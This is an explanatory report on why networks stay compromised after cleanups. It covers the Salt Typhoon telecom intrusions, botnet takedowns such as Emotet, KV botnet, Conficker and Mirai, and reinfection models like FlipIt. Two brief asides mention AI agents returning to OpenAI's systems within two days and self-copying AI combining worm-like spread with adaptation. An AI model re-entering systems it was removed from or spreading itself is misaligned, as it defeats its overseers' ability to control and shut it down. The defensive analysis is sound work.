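In December 2024, Anne Neuberger, a White House security adviser, said none of the affected companies had fully removed the intruders. Later that month, AT&T and Verizon both reported progress.

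AT&T said, "We detect no activity by nation-state actors in our networks at this time." Fortune reported this under a stronger headline, *AT&T says its network is now clear after Salt Typhoon hack* (2024). Verizon (2025) said that it had "contained the activities associated with this particular incident", that it had not detected the intruder for some time, and that an unnamed independent security firm had confirmed the containment. Cybersecurity Dive interpreted both statements as claims that the companies had evicted the group, and noted that neither had said when.

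Neither company quite said that the intruder was gone. AT&T described what it could detect on one day, and Verizon said it had "contained" the activity, which can be true while the intruder is still inside.

T-Mobile reported a better outcome. Jeff Simon, its security chief, said in 2024 that the attacks came from a connected wireline provider's network, and that the provider might still be compromised (ITPro's *T-Mobile security chief insists its defenses stood up to attacks*). One night that November, Simon and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers*.

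Cutting a cable is an unusually convincing way to shut out an intruder because it doesn't depend on software that the intruder may control. It worked for T-Mobile because the team had found the intruder early and knew which system to isolate. Simon also told Axios' *Codebook* (2024) that T-Mobile had no landline network and fairly new equipment, so it had fewer kinds of device to secure than its rivals. But the cut did not help the provider on the other side of the connection.

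### Who disagreed

In June 2025, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked AT&T and Verizon for documents to support their claims. Both confirmed that Mandiant, an incident response company, had assessed their networks, but refused to hand over the assessments. (Mandiant may be the firm that Verizon didn't name.) Cantwell then asked Mandiant, which also did not provide them, apparently because the carriers had told it not to. In February 2026 she called for a hearing with both chief executives, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*. Broadband Breakfast reported that the office of Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, did not seem receptive.

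The carriers' one reasonable argument for secrecy is that a list of weaknesses in a national telephone network would help the next intruder. That is a good reason not to publish the assessments, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a Senate committee that could read them in private.

Warner had access to non-public intelligence but was no more certain. "I believe they're still inside," he said in December 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government* (2025). He added that some parts of the government thought the group was out but "have not shown us". Some of the assessments he received were only that nobody had seen recent evidence of data leaving the networks.

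Researchers told CyberScoop that the carriers' statements were full of legalese, described the networks at only a single moment and ignored the many ways an intruder could get back in.

In 2025 Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's cyber division, described the intruders as "largely contained", "dormant" and "locked into the location they're in", according to CyberScoop's *Top FBI cyber official*. This means they were still in the networks, which contradicts the headlines about AT&T but is consistent with AT&T's own statement, since a dormant intruder produces little or no activity to detect.

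Other governments mostly joined the warnings and didn't dispute particular companies' claims. In an advisory that Cantwell dates to September 2025, US and foreign agencies said Chinese state-sponsored intruders "modify routers to maintain persistent, long-term access to networks". This makes it more plausible that intruders kept their access, but it isn't evidence that they are still in any particular carrier's network.

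### Where matters stood in late 2026

No official seems to have publicly declared all nine carriers clean. In February 2026, Michael Machtinger of the FBI said the threat was "still very, very much ongoing" (CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026)). He was talking about the group and Chinese intelligence generally, and he put the number of affected countries above 80, so his remark doesn't show whether the intruders were still inside AT&T or Verizon. That September, Starks (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* that federal officials had repeatedly warned that the group remained a threat.

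Outside the carriers, the group spent almost a year in the networks of a state's National Guard. In January 2026 the Financial Times reported that it was also thought to have reached email systems used by congressional staff, though ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* cautions that nobody had confirmed whether the intruders read any messages.

Carriers depend on connections to networks they can't clean. In November 2026, journalists obtained a report that CISA had commissioned in 2022 and withheld for four years. It warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks and said that international connections between carriers could give attackers "trusted" access, according to CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*. One weakness it identified was SS7, an old protocol that telephone networks use to exchange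 instructions about calls. A former official told Gallagher that Salt Typhoon used SS7 for some early reconnaissance, but this official and another said the group didn't use it to break in, so fixing SS7 alone would not have kept it out.

A House investigation published in August 2026 found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment and network connections in the US, even though regulators had barred them from offering certain services there. China Mobile's network appeared in routing data for servers that Salt Typhoon used, but the committee didn't allege that company employees took part (SC Media's *Chinese telecom companies retain US network ties despite security concerns*).

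In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules that would have required American carriers to verify their cybersecurity plans every year. It overturned the rules that November, calling them ineffective and partly based on flawed legal analysis. A bill from Warner and Cruz, introduced in September 2026, would instead set up voluntary best practices and optional certification by independent assessors. Even if certification were mandatory, it would mainly show that a carrier follows good practices, and an intruder who got in before the carrier adopted them may remain in the network.

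### Why finding nothing proves little

How much a clean search tells a defender depends on how likely the search was to find an intruder who was there. Call that chance *d*, and let *p* be the chance, before the search, that the intruder remains. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the intruder remains is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose a carrier thinks there is a 50% chance that an intruder is still in its network. If its search would detect the intruder 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 9%. If the search would detect them only 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers it to about 41%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published real ones.

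Searching again helps only if the new search can find what the old one missed. If three searches each have an independent 30% chance of finding an intruder, the probability that one is still present falls from 41% after the first search to about 26% after the third. But if the first search missed the intruder because a server isn't in the inventory, the next two will miss it for the same reason, and the probability stays at 41%.

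Several things probably keep *d* low in a telephone network. Logs may never have existed, or the intruder may have deleted them. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Axios that some landline systems are nearly 50 years old, and that carriers may have overlooked some of the servers they acquired when they bought other companies.

Misuse of legitimate administrative functions is even harder to find. Engineers routinely change router settings, and sometimes have a router copy traffic to another machine to diagnose a fault. An intruder with an engineer's login can do the same to spy on customers. A scan for malicious code would not find this, just as it would not find the VPN that VerdantBamboo set up on a firewall, and the carrier may have no record of approved settings to compare against.

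### What stronger evidence would look like

An independent inspection would be a good start if the inspectors chose which devices to examine, could read their memory and firmware, and reported what they couldn't examine. Mandiant may have done this for AT&T and Verizon, but outsiders can't tell. Debra Jordan, a former FCC official, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that she wasn't convinced carriers would do enough "without a strong verification regime".

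A carrier could also measure *d* directly by having a test team plant harmless implants and unauthorised settings around the network, without telling the searchers, and counting how many they find. If they find three out of ten, their clean report is weak evidence that the network is clean. The test would still overstate the defenders' ability if the real intruder hides better than the test team.

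Rebuilding or replacing equipment reduces the need to find the intruder. This would be slow and expensive for a national carrier, so it would make sense to start with the routers that carry the most traffic and the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps, which were among Salt Typhoon's targets. The carrier would also need new credentials and settings, as the owners of compromised Cisco firewalls did.

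Defenders then monitor the network for a long time. CISA set no end date for the monitoring it required of agencies after SolarWinds, and the National Guard case suggests that a quiet month or two is little evidence that this group has gone. Monitoring is most useful when defenders record enough to notice a single odd login or changed setting, because a patient intruder may do nothing else for months.

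All of this would still leave some doubt, and the intruder could break in again through a connected network the day after the inspection. But it would give the carriers a much better basis for claiming their networks are clean than simply detecting no activity.

### Using a network that may still be compromised

At the December 2024 briefing, officials also gave the public advice that didn't depend on removing the intruders. Greene recommended encryption for both texts and calls, saying "Encryption is your friend," according to Cyber Daily.

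With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles a message and only the recipient's phone has the key to unscramble it. The carrier transports the scrambled version, so an intruder in the carrier's network can copy it but can't read it. (Some computer systems apply a similar idea to their own parts and keep working correctly when a few are compromised, as the section on mathematical models explains.)

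The protection is strong but narrow:

| Information | Can an intruder in the carrier's network get it? |
|---|---|
| The content of messages and calls in an encrypted app | No, unless they also compromise one of the phones or accounts |
| The content of ordinary texts and phone calls | Yes |
| Who called or texted whom by ordinary means, and when | Yes, because the carrier keeps records of it |
| Who contacted whom in an encrypted app | Usually not directly, though some apps connect the two phones to each other, which can reveal internet addresses |
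| When a phone used the app, and how much data it sent | Often |
| Roughly where the phone is | Yes, because the network has to know which mast to use |
| Anything already stolen | Yes |

Much of what Salt Typhoon took was customer records. Verizon said that, while pursuing a small number of targets, the intruder also accessed call records and mobile internet access records of other customers. Such records can be revealing without any audio, for example if they show that a campaign official called a criminal lawyer five times in one night.

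The advice also works only if both people follow it. A senator who uses an encrypted app still makes ordinary calls to anyone who doesn't have it, including constituents. Some apps confirm a new login by sending a code in an ordinary text message, so an intruder who can read that text may be able to take over the account unless the user has set a PIN.

Even so, it was good advice. People could follow it the same day, and it protects their conversations whether or not AT&T and Verizon are right about their networks. It is a form of containment that customers can carry out themselves, which is rarely possible when a supplier is compromised.

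Encrypted calls still need a working network, and Leatherman warned that an intruder can use access gained for spying to cause destruction. The carriers would therefore have to remove the intruder even if every customer took Greene's advice.

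## Botnets: cleaning some machines while others stay infected

Outsiders could not tell how much of Salt Typhoon's access remained, because a dormant intruder in a telephone network gives them nothing to count. Botnets, which are sets of infected machines under common control, are easier to measure. Researchers can often spot these machines because they contact a command server or scan the internet for more victims. By recording that traffic for months or years, researchers can see how many machines drop out and, sometimes, how many come back.

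Botnet cleanups are nearly always partial because the machines belong to thousands of different people, and nobody can make them all reinstall their software at the same time. When one owner cleans a machine properly and reconnects it, many other machines on the internet are still infected.

### Emotet: reinstalled through another botnet

Emotet spread mainly through email attachments, and its operators sold access to infected machines to other criminals. In January 2021, police in Europe and North America took over its command servers and redirected infected machines to police-controlled servers. From late January, they used those servers to send the machines an update set to remove Emotet on 25 April.

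Emotet returned that November. TrickBot, a separate botnet that Emotet had earlier helped to spread, began installing new copies of it.

The police had removed Emotet's command servers and the malware on every machine that received the update, but TrickBot and some of the people able to run Emotet remained. A computer infected with both lost only Emotet in April. Whoever controlled TrickBot could then reinstall Emotet without sending any email, even if Emotet's operators had kept no foothold of their own.

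### Volt Typhoon's routers

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state. It attacked American infrastructure through hijacked routers in homes and small offices, which hid where the attacks came from. In December 2023 the FBI cleaned hundreds of these routers in the United States under a court order that became public the next month.

According to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, the FBI deleted the KV Botnet malware from infected routers and blocked them from communicating with the devices that controlled the botnet. Most of the routers were Cisco and NetGear models so old that their makers no longer issued security updates. The FBI couldn't fix that, so the routers remained vulnerable. The block was also temporary, since an owner would undo it by restarting the router.

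Black Lotus Labs' *KV-botnet* explains that the malware existed only in memory, so restarting an infected router removed it. But restarting a router that the FBI had already cleaned removed the FBI's protection against reinfection.

Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the carrier Lumen, saw the botnet's operators trying to rebuild it in December, probably while the FBI was still at work. The court signed the first warrant on 6 December. The operators then worked for eight hours without a break on 8 December, about ten hours the next day and one hour on 11 December. Their server contacted 3,045 devices in that time. Of these, 2,158 were NetGear ProSAFE firewalls, about a third of all those online worldwide at the time.

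Lumen responded by null-routing the command servers, so that its network discarded any traffic to them. In January it blocked the operators' backup servers too. By the end of that month Black Lotus Labs had seen no new servers and thought this part of the botnet was no longer working.

The same research gives a "net reinfection rate" of 20.69%, but this is much weaker evidence of reinfection than the name suggests. It means that 630 of the 3,045 devices had contact with the operators' server on more than one day in December. Contact on two days could mean that the operators infected a device, lost it and infected it again, or that they tried twice and failed. The figure also doesn't show how many of these devices the FBI had cleaned.

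Some of the surge may not have been a reaction to the FBI. One of the backup servers first contacted an infected device on 5 December, and the operators targeted about 171 NetGear firewalls the same day, before the court had signed any order.

The botnet also had a part called JDY, which scanned the internet for possible targets. The FBI's operation apparently didn't focus on it. JDY shrank from about 1,500 devices to about 650 by mid-January 2024, perhaps because the operators were busy trying to save the routers they were losing. In June 2026, Black Lotus Labs' *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation* reported that JDY had more than 1,500 devices again.

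That is more than double the low point, but only about the size JDY had before the takedown. The mix of devices had changed more, from just two Cisco router models to equipment from at least seven manufacturers by 2026. JDY could have recovered even if every owner of those two Cisco models had thrown them away.

Volt Typhoon may not depend on any one botnet either. In April 2026 the UK's NCSC warned that most China-linked groups were using networks of hijacked devices, that these networks were constantly being updated, and that several groups might share one. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* describes an FBI operation against another botnet, made up of more than 200,000 devices, whose operators tried and failed to stop the FBI. By September 2026 the US government had disrupted three such botnets in under three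 years, according to Lawfare.

### Conficker: a botnet without an operator

Conficker shows how long infections can last after the people behind them have gone. It is a worm, a program that copies itself between machines without anyone directing it, and it appeared in November 2008. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched, and later versions also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords. Conficker turned off Windows updates and popular antivirus products, which made it harder to remove.

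Infected machines checked a new list of web domains for instructions every day. From early 2009, a group of companies and researchers registered or blocked those domains in advance and directed the machines to sinkholes, servers that only record connections. The attackers regained control of part of the botnet that spring but later abandoned it.

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, analysed the sinkhole records for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. They counted internet addresses per hour, because many providers regularly give customers new addresses and a longer count would include the same machine several times. For each country they fitted a curve that rises to a peak and then falls by a constant percentage. The falling part is

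bots(*t*) = *H* e^(−γ(*t* − *t*ₚ))

where *H* is the number of infected machines at the peak, *t*ₚ is the date of the peak and γ is the rate of decline. In the median country γ was 0.009 per week, which works out at a decline of 37% a year. The slowest countries managed about 23% and the fastest more than 50%.

Infections kept rising after the defenders had taken control. The typical country peaked around the end of 2010, nearly two years after the sinkhole records begin. The sinkholes stopped the operators from sending instructions, but the worm could still spread on its own.

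Infections then declined very slowly. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the cleanup began. At the median rate of decline, a million infections would take about 15 years to fall to a thousand.

The 37% is the net result of people cleaning or discarding machines while the worm infected others, including some that had already been cleaned, so it isn't a reinfection rate. Two North American internet providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers were reinfected soon after a cleanup. The Honeynet Project's *KYE Conficker* mentions organisations whose cleaned machines were reinfected after a reboot, and it offered them a "vaccination" tool that blocked the worm. Neither source gives a reinfection rate.

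Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to help internet providers notify infected customers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster in those countries. The providers may simply have ignored a botnet that nobody was using. If so, that was probably a mistake, because a machine with Conficker is open to other malware too. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records. (The overlap was 6% when the researchers compared the records day by day, which reduces the errors from changing addresses.)

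In many countries, the number of infections fell more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista. Much of the decline may therefore have come from people buying new computers. Automatic updates seem to matter more than campaigns, since countries with a lot of unlicensed software had far higher infection peaks, and people with pirated copies of Windows often turn updates off.

### Mirai: a trial with 123 customers

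Mirai infects devices such as cameras, video recorders and home routers, often by trying default passwords. Like KV Botnet, Mirai stops running when the device loses power, but the device remains vulnerable.

*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports the best experiment on cleaning it up. The researchers worked with a European internet provider that has several million customers and puts those with infected devices in a "walled garden". A quarantined customer can reach only 41 approved websites, such as those of banks and antivirus companies, and sees a page about the infection. Customers can usually release themselves by filling in a form about what they did to fix the problem, so leaving quarantine doesn't prove that a device is clean.

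Between June and October 2017 the provider quarantined 97 customers with its usual message. The researchers then randomly assigned 123 others to quarantine with a clearer message (40 customers), an email (40) or no notice for 14 days (43). They also followed infected customers on two of the provider's other networks, where nobody received notices.

The team checked for infections using reports from Shadowserver, a security non-profit, and traffic to decoy devices and unused internet addresses. A customer counted as clean if the infection disappeared within 14 days and didn't show up again over the next 21 days.

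| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, clearer message | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Quarantine, usual message | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| No notice, cheaper brand | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| No notice, business customers | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Quarantine clearly helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only about 40 people. Emails made no measurable difference. The clearer message did slightly better than the usual one, but the difference could be due to chance.

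Surprisingly, 74% of customers who were not notified also got rid of the infection. People switch their devices off, which removes Mirai, and about 37% of the infections in this group disappeared from records of traffic to unused addresses within an hour. Businesses are more likely to leave equipment running, which would explain why their infections lasted longer.

Quarantine also had drawbacks. Of the 97 customers who got the usual message, 18 said they couldn't work because of the quarantine, and five threatened to cancel their contracts. Çetin and colleagues thought providers had too little incentive to use quarantine widely.

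### How often Mirai came back

Only five of those 97 customers (5%) showed up as infected again between November 2017 and early April 2018. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' laboratory results. They infected seven vulnerable devices, restarted them, confirmed that Mirai had stopped running, and reconnected them to the internet. Six became infected again. The router was reinfected in less than two minutes on average, and the slowest of the six took 47 minutes. The seventh, a camera, stayed clean for 48 hours because it refused all logins for 30 minutes after a wrong password.

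Customers had probably done more than restart their devices. About 40% of quarantined customers told the provider they had disconnected a device, compared with 7.5% of those who got only an email. Others changed passwords or reset their routers, which on some models blocks access to the device from the internet. About a third ran antivirus software on a PC, which doesn't remove malware from a camera, but most of them eventually fixed the problem.

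This doesn't explain why most customers who received no notice also stayed clean for at least three weeks. Çetin and colleagues admitted they had no satisfactory explanation.

I think the 5% understates how often Mirai returned, because it counts only reappearances after the first 35 days. The researchers couldn't tell a quick reinfection from an infection that had never gone away, so they treated any earlier reappearance as the original infection. Of all 220 customers, 34 (15%) reappeared during the last 21 of those 35 days. Some had presumably never been clean, but the laboratory results suggest that when reinfection happens, it tends to happen fast.

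A different count at a medium-sized provider also suggests that repeat problems were common. Çetin, Altena and colleagues recorded 1,736 quarantines among 1,208 customers between April and October 2017, so some customers were quarantined more than once. The count doesn't show whether their infections had returned or the first cleanup had failed.

### Hijacked websites

*Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2016) covers a larger sample of 760,935 website hijackings that Google's Safe Browsing service identified between July 2014 and June 2015. The intruder typically uses somebody else's web server for free hosting or to attract visitors.

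Getting owners' attention was again a large part of the problem. Google's *Helping webmasters re-secure their sites* reports that 75% of owners who had registered with Google and received an email secured their pages. Among owners whose email address Google didn't have, the figure was 54% with a warning in visitors' browsers and 43% with a warning in search results. Owners who register are probably more attentive to begin with, so the email may explain only part of the difference.

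The researchers then watched recently cleaned sites and found that "12% were compromised again in 30 days", according to Help Net Security's *Solutions for the hijacked websites problem*. They took this as a sign that it is hard to find the cause of a break-in rather than just its side effects. An owner might delete a hundred spam pages but leave the outdated plug-in that let the intruder add them.

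The reinfection rates for websites (12% in a month) and cameras (5% in five months) are not directly comparable because they cover different periods. The website figure covers the first 30 days after a cleanup, while the Mirai figure for cameras leaves out at least the first 35 days after an infection was found. A fair comparison might show a much smaller gap.

### Why some machines stay clean

The clearest difference between these cases is whether the cleanup closed the way in. The laboratory devices went back online with the same passwords and open connections, and most were reinfected in less than an hour. A customer who unplugged a camera closed the way in completely without understanding the infection. Website owners can't do this because a site is useless if no one can reach it, so they have to find the flaw or stolen password that let the intruder in.

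With a worm, attempts to reinfect a cleaned machine come from other infected machines, so the danger depends partly on how many of these remain. Every owner who cleans up therefore makes other people's machines slightly safer. If each infected machine infects fewer than one other on average before somebody cleans it, the worm eventually dies out (the next section explains this threshold).

A worm also keeps trying the same few methods, even after they stop working. Once an owner has fixed the flaws it uses, further attempts do no harm. This supports Aldridge's view that responders can clean machines one at a time when the malware is automated, as long as they also fix the flaws.

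A human operator behaves differently. Volt Typhoon's operators concentrated on one type of firewall, switched to backup servers, and later had a botnet made of different devices. They could also contact thousands of devices from one server in a few days. Cleaning 90% of the routers in such a botnet would not reduce the risk to the rest by 90%, because the operators don't need the other infected routers to carry out the attack. (AI systems that copy themselves could combine a worm's spread with an operator's ability to adapt.)

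An operator who just needs some routers has little reason to go back to any particular one. If a household replaces its old router, the operator can use a neighbour's. VerdantBamboo and Velvet Ant, by contrast, wanted access to particular organisations, so they kept returning to the same victims.

The percentages for Mirai and hijacked websites are a poor guide to what a company should expect after removing a spy, because they are averages over victims, most of whom nobody had singled out. A company that an intruder has pursued for three years could face a far higher risk, but we can't estimate how much higher from these studies.

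The household with the new router has recovered for its own purposes, but the organisations that Volt Typhoon spies on gain very little, because the group can attack them through someone else's router.

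## Mathematical models of recovery against an intruder who returns

A mathematical model can show how the chance that a spy returns after a cleanup depends on things the defender can change, such as how many footholds the team has to find and how quickly it notices a return. Nobody has good figures to put into such a model, so companies can't use it to estimate the chance itself, just as they can't use the botnet studies. The numbers below are illustrative unless attributed to a named study.

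### Finding every foothold

Suppose an intruder has *n* footholds in a network, and responders find each one with probability *q*, independently of the others. The probability that they find all of them is

*q*ⁿ

This falls quickly as *n* grows:

| Chance of finding each foothold | 5 footholds | 10 footholds | 40 footholds | 100 footholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 67% | 37% |
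| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

A team with a 95% chance of finding each foothold will miss at least one of 40 about seven times out of eight. To have a 95% chance of finding all 40, it would need about a 99.87% chance of finding each one.

Reducing the number of footholds the team has to find is often easier. If 30 of the 40 are stolen passwords and the organisation resets every password, those 30 stop working whether or not the team knew about them. Ten remain, and with a 95% chance of removing each one, the chance of complete removal rises from 13% to 60%. The same reasoning supports CISA's full password change after SolarWinds and the cutoff date that Zeabur could have set for its tokens.

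The formula assumes that all footholds are equally easy to find, but they aren't. Suppose the team has a 99% chance of finding each of 39 footholds, but only a 30% chance of finding the 40th. The chance of finding all 40 is then about 20%, and it can't exceed 30% however good the rest of the search is. Velvet Ant's forgotten load balancer was one of these hard-to-find footholds.

Independence is also doubtful, though the error can go the other way. A team might have a complete inventory 95% of the time and find every foothold in those cases, but find none in the other 5%. Its chance of finding any particular foothold is still 95%, but its chance of finding all 40 is now 95% as well.

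### The share of time spent clean

An intruder who keeps coming back leaves the defender with a network that alternates between clean and compromised. Let *T* be the average length of a clean spell and *D* the average time the defender takes to detect and remove each return. Over many cycles, the share of time the network is clean is

*T* / (*T* + *D*)

If clean spells last 90 days and each removal takes 10, the network is clean 90% of the time. If they last 2 days and each removal takes 15, the figure is 12%. (Two days is how long AI agents took to return to OpenAI's systems in July 2026, but the 15 is invented.)

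The clean share depends only on the ratio of the two times. In the second example, either doubling the clean spell to 4 days or halving the removal time to 7.5 days raises the clean share to 21%. The defender usually has more control over the removal time, since the clean spell depends partly on how hard the intruder tries to return.

Some current research does not model the intruder's return. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) describes how to plan which components to repair first and how to repair them. In its model, once every component has recovered, the system stays recovered with probability 1, whatever the defender does next. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) similarly has a final state that needs no further response. In the formula, this makes *T* infinite and the clean share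 100%. The simplification is reasonable for planning a few days of repairs, but it leaves out an intruder who still has access elsewhere.

The formula's weak point is *D*, because defenders can measure it only for returns they eventually detect. A company that catches nine returns after 5 days each, with clean spells averaging 90 days between them, would calculate that it is clean 95% of the time. If a tenth return went unnoticed for 343 days, as long as X2 was in OPM's network, that one return would raise the average removal time to 39 days and lower the clean share to 70%.

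A network can be clean most of the time and still suffer significant damage. One that is clean 99% of the time is compromised for more than three and a half days a year, and Zeabur's attacker needed only hours.

### Spread from machine to machine

Malware that spreads by itself adds another problem, because every machine the team hasn't cleaned can infect those it has. Epidemiologists describe this with the susceptible–infected–susceptible (SIS) model. Each machine is either susceptible or infected, and a cleaned machine becomes susceptible again. If *i* is the infected share of machines, *b* the rate at which an infected machine infects others, and *c* the rate at which defenders clean infected machines, then

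d*i*/d*t* = *b i*(1 − *i*) − *c i*

The first term is new infections, which need both an infected machine and a susceptible one. The second term is cleaning.

Infection dies out only if cleaning outpaces spreading, so that *c* is greater than *b*. Say an infected machine infects another every 20 days on average (*b* = 0.05 per day) and stays infected for 10 days (*c* = 0.1). A small outbreak then halves about every 14 days. If the malware spreads four times as fast, with *b* = 0.2, half of all machines end up infected and stay that way, although the defenders work as hard as before. (Conficker's slow decline suggests that cleaning was only just ahead of spreading.)

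This version lets any machine infect any other, but in a real network the threshold depends on which machines can reach each other. *Epidemic Thresholds with External Agents* (2013) gives the condition *b*λ₁ < 1, where *b* is now the infection rate along one connection divided by the cleaning rate, and λ₁ is a number that grows with the density of connections. If every machine connects to 20 others, λ₁ is 20. If infected machines are cleaned after 10 days on average, each must then infect any given neighbour less often than once in 200 days to meet the condition. Cutting the connections to five per machine relaxes that limit to once in 50 days, so containment can help to end an infection even though it doesn't clean any machines.

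Now add a source outside the network, such as a supplier's compromised server, that infects each susceptible machine at a constant rate *s*:

d*i*/d*t* = (*b i* + *s*)(1 − *i*) − *c i*

When no machine is infected, the right-hand side equals *s*, which is positive, so a clean network doesn't stay clean even if the defenders are well past the threshold.

For one organisation with 1,000 machines, suppose *s* is 0.00001 per day, or one successful entry every 100 days across the whole network. With the slower malware above, each entry infects two machines on average before the team has dealt with it, and at a typical moment only 0.2 machines are infected. Most managers would be happy with that. But the probability of getting through *t* days with no entry at all is

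e^(−*t*/100)

which is 74% for a month and 2.6% for a year, and keeps falling towards zero. Faster cleaning makes each entry shorter and smaller but doesn't change these probabilities. Better defences do, up to a point. If entries become ten times rarer, the 2.6% applies to ten years and not one. The organisation is permanently safe only if the rate is zero, which means that somebody has removed the outside source or closed every way in from it.

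*Epidemic Thresholds with External Agents* also studies outside infection, but its source exists only while at least one machine in the network is infected, so an epidemic can still die out for good. That assumption doesn't fit a spy with access to a supplier, who keeps that access after the customer cleans its last machine.

The constant rate is the least realistic part of this model. It suits a worm better than a person, who may try much harder after an eviction, as Volt Typhoon's operators did, or may lose interest. If the intruder loses interest, so that the rate of entry starts at one in 100 days and halves every 100 days, the expected number of entries over all future time is about 1.4. The chance that the intruder never gets back in is then about 24%, whereas at a constant rate the intruder would eventually return.

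### FlipIt: when to reset

Organisations often change passwords or rebuild servers on a schedule, without evidence that anyone has broken in. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) analyses this as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a password, a server or a whole network. Either player can move at any time, and a move gives that player full control of the resource. Neither can see who has control without making a move. Each tries to maximise the time it holds the resource, minus a penalty for each move it makes.

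Suppose the defender resets every *R* days and the attacker breaks in every *A* days, with *A* at least as long as *R*, and neither knows the other's timing. The attacker holds the resource for this share of the time:

*R* / (2*A*)

The attacker breaks in during a fraction *R*/*A* of the intervals between resets. On average the break-in comes halfway through the interval, so the attacker keeps control for the remaining half. With resets every 30 days (*R*) and break-ins every 60 days (*A*), the attacker controls the system 25% of the time.

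A fixed schedule fails badly once the attacker learns it. Somebody with a stolen password can find out when it changed by trying to log in. If the password always changes on the first of the month, the attacker breaks in again on the second and keeps access for the rest of the month.

The defender can prevent this by choosing the times at random, so that the time since the last reset says nothing about when the next will come. If the gaps follow an exponential distribution with an average of *R* days, an attacker who moves every *A* days has a share of

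(*R*/*A*)(1 − e^(−*A*/*R*))

and van Dijk and colleagues prove that knowing the time of the last reset doesn't help. With both sides moving every 30 days on average, the attacker's share of the time is:

| Defender's schedule | Attacker doesn't know when the last reset was | Attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Random | 63% | 63% |

Random timing is much better against an attacker who pays attention, as the intruders in the earlier cases generally did. It is slightly worse against one who does not, because some of the gaps are long.

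The defender can do better still by waiting a fixed minimum time plus a random delay between resets. In simulations by van Dijk and colleagues, this improved the defender's result by between 15% and 140%, depending on the costs. They could not establish whether this schedule is the best possible.

Frequent resets can also make the attacker give up. Suppose each break-in costs the attacker as much as 20 days of control is worth to them. If the defender resets more often than every 20 days, even an attacker who knows the schedule loses more than they gain by breaking in. If each reset costs the defender the equivalent of two days of control, the defender then keeps the resource all the time for about 10% of its value. Van Dijk and colleagues concluded that defenders should make resets cheap, for example by running servers as virtual machines that staff can rebuild from a clean copy.

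All of this assumes that a reset removes the attacker completely, so that returning takes the full effort again. But an intruder who holds a key the defender forgot to revoke can get back in with almost no effort. If the effort of returning falls from the equivalent of 20 days of control to half a day, the defender would have to reset more than twice a day to make returning unprofitable. Thorough eradication is therefore useful even to a defender who fully expects the intruder to come back, because it makes each return harder.

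Later versions relax some of the rules. Van Dijk and colleagues themselves sketched one in which a cheap move, such as patching, can't dislodge an attacker who used an unknown flaw, but an expensive one, such as reinstalling the software, can. *FlipThem* (2014) extends the game to several resources, while *BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds insiders but keeps the rule that nobody can hold part of a resource. Less is known about players who adapt to each other. *QFlip* (2019) notes that the original paper left many questions about them open, and trains a reinforcement-learning program to play the game.

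### Staying correct with some machines compromised

The models above treat any compromise as a failure. Other researchers assume that an intruder will always hold some machines, and study how the whole system can keep working correctly.

Ostrovsky and Yung (1991), in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, modelled an adversary that moves around a network like a virus. It can control up to a fixed fraction of the machines in any one round, and over time it may control each of them at some point. They showed that the network can still compute correctly if it has enough redundancy and defenders detect infected machines as fast as the adversary infects new ones. Ostrovsky and Yung thought this rate of detection was reasonable to expect in practice, but it would not have been reasonable to expect at the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM).

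In 2002, Castro and Liskov, in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, described a practical system for surviving what computer scientists call Byzantine faults, in which a machine may behave in any way at all, including lying. Several servers, called replicas, run copies of the same service. They agree on each answer, so the honest ones can outvote the others. The system works if fewer than a third of the replicas are faulty, or in symbols

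*n* > 3*f*

where *n* is the number of replicas and *f* the number of faulty ones. The smallest useful system has four replicas and tolerates one fault. Here is why three would not be enough:

1. One replica may be faulty and refuse to respond, so the service can't wait for all four. It has to accept a new piece of data once three have stored it.
2. When someone later reads the data, the service again has to answer after hearing from three.
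3. Any two groups of three out of four share at least two replicas.
4. At most one of those two is lying, so at least one honest replica has the new data.

With three replicas, each group would have only two members. The groups might share just one replica, and that could be the liar.

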